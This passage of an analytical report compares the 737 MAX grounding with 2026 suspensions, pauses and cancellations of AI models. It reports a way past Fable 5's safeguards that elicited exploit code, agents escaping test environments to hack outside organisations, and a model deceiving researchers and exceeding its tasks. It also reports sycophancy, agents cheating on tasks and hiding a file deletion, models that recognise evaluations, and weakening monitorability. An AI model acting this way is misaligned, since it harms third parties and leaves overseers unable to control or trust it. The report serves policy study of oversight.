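The MAX supports the case for the higher levels. An auditor who read only the documents Boeing chose to submit would probably have missed the test pilot's slow response to MCAS in the simulator. An auditor with access to the simulator records might have found it, if they knew what to look for. Auditors could not halt a model themselves, but their findings would give the Commission or another authority better evidence for halting one.

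All three proposals leave open what a developer should do in the first hours after discovering that a released model is dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, addresses this question by borrowing from how companies respond to cyberattacks. It recommends that developers prepare in advance to block certain users, limit how often people can use a model, remove a capability, forbid some uses, or shut the model down.

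Like the range of airworthiness directives, these options carry the risk that a developer will try a mild one first when it should shut the model down. The FAA did much the same after the Lion Air crash, when it settled for a new procedure instead of grounding the plane.

The plan depends on the developer keeping control of access, so O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude models with published weights. They also recommend agreeing with business customers in advance that the developer may restrict or cut off a model. Otherwise the developer might hesitate in an emergency because a hospital or bank had built services on the model and had no replacement ready.

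## AI models withdrawn or held back so far

The US government has forced frontier models off the market only once, in June 2026, and the main one was available to the public again 19 days later. A few other governments have blocked chatbots in their own countries for up to a month. Developers have acted more often than governments, by delaying or cancelling releases or pausing part of their training. None of these government or developer actions stopped the rest of the industry.

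### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend computer systems.

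Fable 5 was for everyone and had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that seem to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that narrowly got past them would still be far from dangerous.

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a government letter citing national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately.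 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

According to Anthropic, the order did not stop the company from training its next model, but foreign staff could no longer use these two models to help.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that the government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This account of the government's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

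Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If those tests are right, the government suspended Fable 5 for something many products on the market could do. Regulators could leave older 737s flying because those aircraft lacked MCAS, but there was no such difference between Fable 5 and its rivals.

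The government could reply that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards and the weaker models did not, so a way past the safeguards was more worrying in Fable 5, even if the first people to find one had done nothing remarkable with it. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed none of those abilities, and that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of them, even though the US and British governments and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. That is fairly strong evidence, but within three days of public use, people had found something the testers missed.

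Anthropic's broadest objection was that a standard of recalling any model with one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It suspected that nobody could yet make a model's safeguards perfect and that every safeguard in the industry had narrow weaknesses.

This follows only if the government treats a weakness as equally serious in every model. It could reasonably be stricter about models with exceptional hacking abilities, of which there were few in June 2026. But the warning was plausible, because at about the same time as the government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, it asked OpenAI, another leading developer, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

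Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. When it published its objections, it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. The FAA also grounded the MAX before it could explain the crashes, but it published an order describing the evidence it relied on.

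### How the two models came back

The two sides negotiated for the next two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because Anthropic knew who would use it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and then through cloud companies.

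Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. US law does not require AI models to be approved before release, but for about two weeks export controls had given the government a power similar to the FAA's power to withhold a certificate.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's own figures, it stops the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests in ordinary programming more often than before.

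The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, CAISI, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI found both sets extraordinarily strong, even though weakness in the earlier set had led to the suspension.

The repair to Fable 5 dealt with one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. The redesigned MAX should stay controllable even if MCAS activates when it shouldn't, but Fable 5 has no equivalent protection inside the model. If someone gets past all the filters, the model can still do whatever it could before.

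Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging these weaknesses, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A shared scale would help officials and developers talk about the same thing, but the draft doesn't set a score at which a government should suspend a model. The companies drafting it also sell models it would be used to judge.

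In the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses promptly and provide computing power for official tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they broke out of their controlled environment, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). MacRumors (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

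OpenAI responded mainly by restricting its own research. The details are in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and, two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

- Straight after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly.
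- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.
- It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August.
- On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Unlike the government orders described here, these measures stopped some frontier training. But OpenAI continued with smaller runs, and it did not mention withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers. It believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

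OpenAI then built a test modelled on the incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, never did. Boeing's engineers similarly checked their repair by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator. The AI test is less conclusive, because a model that behaves well in it can still behave badly in a situation nobody has tested.

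Similarly, Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests between April and July, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). For the tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and in one case an outside company had set up the environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of its own closed test environments to reach outside systems, though models did take advantage of some mistakes in the set-up.

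Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By the start of September it had resumed most of that training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

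In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed the pauses. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Fortune (2026) they now seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. Their descriptions of the pauses therefore call for some caution, though the pauses themselves were costly.

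Meta said in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. It was the third developer to have much the same kind of accident within a few months. This looks more like a fault shared between companies than anything in the MAX crashes did, since the developers train agents in broadly similar ways and reward them for completing difficult tasks. But mistakes in the test environments were part of the cause, and a company can correct those without changing the model. Each developer paused only some of its own work, and no government ordered the others to stop.

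### Models that developers delayed or cancelled

On 7 August, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level of its own safety rules. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release and told the White House, which had not ordered the delay.

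OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the level but that its added safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the same week (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September. The company said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they set.

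OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-behaved model yet and had singled out its respect for limits. So an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next. Aircraft makers have less of this problem, because a software correction becomes part of a written design that engineers can copy into later aircraft.

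In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wanted companies to slow the release of models whose risks they had not dealt with but continue the research needed to understand them, which would be a product-level halt.

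Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily remove the cause of the failures. This matters for any AI recall because the developer will usually be under pressure to show that the product now passes. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that governments should set enforceable limits rather than focus on slowing down.

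Google restricted its own flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same week. It gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first, to keep hackers from misusing the model, and voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, but that Google had set no date for a general launch.

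Google was more worried about people misusing Gemini 4 Argon than about the model acting on its own. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it had tried to cheat its grading.

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a New York Post report that the inquiry had been under way for months. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

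The inquiry covered several companies, so it was wider than any of the halts. However, no one lost access to a model because of the demand for documents that Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October.

### Earlier cases in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia, and at OpenAI

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority cited a recent leak of users' chat titles and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable there.

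ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, after OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used for training and asked new users to confirm their age. OpenAI knew how to get the order lifted because the Italian data protection authority had given it a list of changes to make by the end of April. Anthropic had no such list in June 2026. But the Italian changes were mostly to notices, forms and sign-up pages, which were easier to specify than what would make a model safe.

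In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery and released the update anyway.

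OpenAI could act quickly because the previous version was ready to use, whereas airlines could not turn a MAX back into an older 737. Few users lost anything they wanted to keep, so a developer has little reason to resist this kind of halt if it notices the fault before people depend on the new version.

In January 2026, several governments blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been using it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines soon after. X restricted the editing of such pictures. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after receiving assurances from the company. British and EU regulators opened investigations but left Grok available.

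### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What carried on | Days | Condition of return | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak and privacy concerns | Italian regulator | ChatGPT in Italy | ChatGPT elsewhere | 28 | Privacy information, a right to object, age confirmation | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery | OpenAI | The update | The previous version | For good | None | GPT-5, August 2025 |
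| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Governments in Asia | Grok in their countries | Grok elsewhere | 22 in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia | Limits on image editing and assurances | Grok 4.20, February 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A way past Fable 5's safeguards | US government, then Anthropic for American users | Both models | Anthropic's other models | 19 for Fable 5 | A new classifier, after talks with the government | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
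| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Agents hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs | 14, longer for some runs | Stronger isolation and monitoring | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks | Monitoring and better-secured test environments | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
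| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Strong hacking abilities | OpenAI | Release and some development | Some training and testing | 27 | Safeguards and limited access to hacking abilities | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results in two safety tests | OpenAI | Release | GPT-6 Astra | For good | None | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Fear of misuse by hackers | Google | General release | Use by vetted experts | No end date at launch | Access in stages | Wider release of Argon itself |

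Every government in the table restricted a product already in use. Only developers held anything back before release or stopped training, and they decided when to resume. Every case except the two training pauses was a product-level halt.

None of these halts followed mass deaths. The developers delayed GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and restricted Argon as precautions, before any of them had harmed the public. The US government likewise suspended Fable 5 over what someone might do with it. These cases don't show that governments would also respond to a deadly AI accident with a short halt on one model, just as nobody could have predicted the response to Fukushima from routine shutdowns at Japanese reactors.

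The table also leaves out unreleased models that developers dropped without telling the public. A company might drop a model because it behaves poorly, costs too much to run or gives disappointing results. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, but outsiders cannot tell how unusual that cancellation was.

### Why 19 days and not 616

The American ban on flying the MAX lasted 616 days, about 32 times as long as the public went without Fable 5. Much of the difference comes from the repairs. Anthropic trained one classifier and could apply it to every user's requests from its own computers. Boeing's repair also required airlines to modify hundreds of jets and retrain their pilots.

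The two repairs also had to meet different standards. The FAA wanted evidence that the whole flight control system was safe, whereas Fable 5's classifier mainly had to stop one known technique. If the Commerce Department had demanded proof that nobody could find another way past the safeguards, Fable 5 might never have returned, since Anthropic doubts that any developer could provide such proof.

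The grounding of the MAX 9 in January 2024 is a fairer comparison. It lasted almost three weeks, about as long as the suspension of Fable 5, and also followed an event in which nobody died. In both cases the people in charge thought they knew what was wrong and could check a limited repair. One would expect a short halt under those conditions, for either an aircraft or a model.

The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was long relative to the time between model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, along with a restricted Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Fable 5 had been the newest version for 84 days, and the public had been without it for 19 of them, or 23%. The MAX's 616-day grounding was about 8% of the roughly 20 years between the first deliveries of the previous 737 generation and those of the MAX. The comparison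 is rough, because Fable 5.1 was a smaller step than a new generation of aircraft, but it suggests that the suspension was less trivial than the number of days implies.

A 616-day suspension would have kept Fable 5 off the market until February 2028. Anthropic had released two newer versions by November 2026, so a suspension that long would also have had to cover Fable 5's successors. Otherwise, it would soon have applied only to a model that few people still wanted.

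## Would a severe AI disaster stop one model or all frontier development?

If a severe AI disaster involved one company's model, governments would probably order that model off the market and let other developers continue. They would be more likely to halt all frontier development if several companies' models failed in similar ways, but even then they might only slow development or ban one use of the models. Nobody has yet traced a disaster as deadly as the MAX crashes to a frontier model, so the evidence comes from tests, opinion polls and smaller incidents.

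### Why governments might stop only one model

In June 2026 the US government could name the two models it wanted stopped, and Anthropic could switch them off. Existing legal powers work best against particular models already on sale. Stopping companies from training new ones would probably require a new law, and legislatures rarely pass one in the first days after a disaster, when people most want action.

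Most customers would have something else to use. The developer could move them to an older model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and competitors would take the rest. Airlines coped with the MAX grounding similarly, by flying older 737s.

An older model can also be much less dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute first turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with an unrelated fault stopping its last test, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every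 time. If criminals used GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a power company, going back to GPT-6 Astra would achieve little, but going back to GPT-5.6 Sol might remove most of the danger.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is not safer in every respect, though. It was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and in OpenAI's later tests it attacked the surrounding security systems far more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If OpenAI went back to Sol, it would be using a model that is worse at hacking than Astra but more likely to hack without being asked.

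Companies and governments also have strong reasons to keep the rest of the industry going. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which argues that AI companies should not set their own pace, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. By stopping only one model, a government could respond to a disaster and keep most of these commercial, military and strategic benefits.

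Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in a September 2026 essay for companies to improve their models more slowly, but he agrees with part of the argument about China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him accepting that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of China's. If that lead were six months, a halt as long as the MAX grounding would last more than three times as long as the lead.

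### How much failure rates differ

No single part, like MCAS, distinguishes one AI model from another, but models differ greatly in how often they misbehave in tests. The security start-up Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The figures for the two worst models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

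| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. If an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash caused a disaster, OpenAI could cite this gap and ask regulators to leave its models alone. Google could make a similar argument for Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results therefore support acting against one model rather than the whole industry, or even all of its developer's models.

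The ranking is weaker evidence about disasters because the tasks were ordinary. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a sign of worse problems when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the model with the highest score is the most likely to kill people. The ranking can also change quickly. OpenAI's agents caused the best-known break-in of the summer, but by December its newest models had the lowest scores.

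Even a low rate of cheating may be too high. The best model in the table cheated in 0.8% of runs, or one in 125, whereas aviation rules allow a "hazardous" failure no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The comparison is loose because most cheating does little damage, but at that rate a million tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating.

In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people got past the safeguards of all 24 ranked models, succeeding in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least. If one known way past the safeguards were enough for a withdrawal, all 24 would have to be withdrawn. This supports Anthropic's warning in June that the government's standard would halt every frontier release if officials applied it to the whole industry (also reported in Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to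 shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Officials could avoid this by setting a maximum success rate for such attempts, but no American or European law specifies one.

### What models from different companies share

Developers train their models on much of the same text and refine them with similar methods, so different models may have the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for shared faults by checking whether models made the same mistakes when given the same questions. It used two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and the scores that 20 models gave job applicants' CVs.

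In one of the public collections, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some agreement is expected because companies build several models from the same base, but a Google model and one from a company called Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which suggests that shared faults could be most common among frontier models.

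*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a measure that also counts cases where only one of two models is wrong. Each model answered each hard science question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one error, the score is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. If 24 of the 25 pairs contained an error and 12 contained the same wrong answer twice, the score would be 0.5. Differences in how models seem to produce their answers helped predict which ones would fail together.

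Smaller studies are less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, but there were too few shared errors to rule out that they chose the same wrong answers by chance. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculations. The pattern of results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash differed somewhat from those of most other models, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

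Choosing the same wrong answer in a science test is very different from causing the same disaster, and badly written questions may explain some of the agreement. Cheating by agents is more relevant. AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). CyberScoop reported that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that researchers blamed the techniques developers use to train and align their models.

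These results are compatible with Gray Swan's, because models can share a tendency but differ greatly in its strength. Sensors failed on older 737s too, but those planes didn't have MCAS, so the failures were only a nuisance. After an AI disaster, other developers would have to show a similar difference between their models and the one that failed. They could cite lower failure rates, but regulators would probably find those less convincing than the absence of MCAS.

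In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with Boeing before the crashes and see four of the same organizational problems: pressure to ship products, treating a lack of accidents as proof of safety, safety information that doesn't reach the people in charge, and oversight that loses its independence. If they are right that AI companies share these problems, a disaster at one would be a reason to distrust all of them.

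But regulators let Boeing's other airliners keep flying despite the organisational failings at Boeing and the FAA, which Congress addressed with new certification rules. Governments might likewise respond to bad practices at AI companies by halting only one model and writing new rules for all companies.

### Whether anyone could test a repair

AI developers can't test a repair as thoroughly as Boeing tested the new MCAS software, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such a model might pass the test and still misbehave in ordinary use.

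AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control the reasoning they do write when asked to. After a disaster, investigators who read a model's reasoning might therefore learn less about what went wrong. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, had already examined in May how incidents might become harder to investigate.

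If nobody can establish why a model failed, regulators can't rule out the same fault in others, which is an argument for a wide halt. But a halt that lasts until developers can prove a repair might never end, so officials might instead settle for containing the next failure, as regulators did with the Boeing 787's batteries. They could strictly limit which computer systems a model can reach, though a capable model, unlike a battery, can look for ways around those limits.

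### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but only a minority want it to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that more people wanted to slow development than to stop it. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

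Americans were already cautious about AI in 2025, when 80% told Gallup that the government should keep safety rules for AI even if development became slower. In Quinnipiac University Poll's survey, 86% supported independent safety standards on the same condition, but the two questions differ, so the six-point gap may not reflect a change in opinion. Support for a halt depends even more on wording. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. In the Quinnipiac poll, which asked about "powerful" systems and offered slowing down as an alternative, 30% supported a halt.

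A disaster could plausibly turn the minority for stopping into a majority. A little over two-fifths of the people who now prefer to slow down would have to switch to stopping. Reassurance from the industry might not do much to prevent this, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The argument about China is also weaker with the public than with the president. Only about half of Americans think it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer say this about competing with China.

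But public anger after a disaster could fade before it produced a law. Unlike the local leaders who kept Japan's reactors shut, American voters can't veto the training of a model, and few think one party is better at handling AI than the other.

### Who expects a wide halt and who doubts it

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thinks a disaster could discredit the whole field. In February 2026 he warned that commercial pressure had made an AI equivalent of the *Hindenburg* airship fire a real risk. The best reply is that passenger airships had few customers, and aeroplanes were about to take most of them. Far more people use AI, and no rival technology is ready to replace it.

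Writers on AI risk call an incident a **warning shot** if it is bad enough to alarm people but leaves them time to act. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants frontier development to stop but argued in 2022 that a warning shot probably wouldn't make governments respond sensibly. His main example was the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people suspected it had begun with a laboratory accident, yet governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them.

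A government can halt a whole kind of research after an accident. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories in which nobody died, the United States stopped funding much of the gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, which can make viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted more than three years and covered every laboratory that depended on the money. President Trump ordered another in May 2025. The government could do this easily because it paid for much of the research and few companies earned money from it, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI development.

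Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that a developer would stop using a model after catching it trying to escape. Sceptics in the company could treat the attempt as a fluke and point out that competitors would carry on. The incidents of summer 2026 partly fit this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic resumed most of their paused training within weeks, and OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. But both companies had paused some training, at considerable cost, over incidents that killed nobody.

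Those incidents also increased support for slowing the whole industry. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development (*Pacing the Frontier* (2026)). They acknowledged that the technical and legal tools for this do not yet exist. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz reported. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal.

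Slowing development is different from halting it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected progress to remain rapid, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he argued, people would know they only wanted rules that suited them.

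Their behaviour that summer gives Sacks's challenge some force. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to racing drivers slowing down under a yellow flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Within about two weeks, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and three other developers had announced updates to their leading models.

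Fazl Barez of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that there was real momentum for a slowdown but that people still had to work out what to do during a pause. A law might settle some of this in advance. Amodei proposed principles for such a law in November, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a "speed limit" meant to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. If such a limit were already in force when a disaster happened, a government could tighten it for every developer at once, which would be much easier than designing a halt from scratch.

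### Three possible disasters

The conditions that made earlier halts narrow or wide suggest that three hypothetical AI disasters would lead to different responses. In each one, several hundred people die, about as many as in the MAX crashes.

| | Cyberattack using one company's model | Biological attack using published weights | Similar failures in several companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might other models share the fault? | Those with similar hacking skills | Those with similar knowledge of biology | Yes, very likely |
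| Can officials stop only the model involved? | Yes | No, because copies are out of reach | Yes, but that would leave the others |
| What could people use instead? | Older and rival models | Models that developers keep on their own computers | Chatbots and human workers |
| Could engineers test a repair? | Partly, against the known technique | They could not repair existing copies | Only partly |
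| Likelier response | A halt on one model | A ban on publishing the weights of capable models | A halt on unsupervised agents, and perhaps on some training |

### A cyberattack using one company's model

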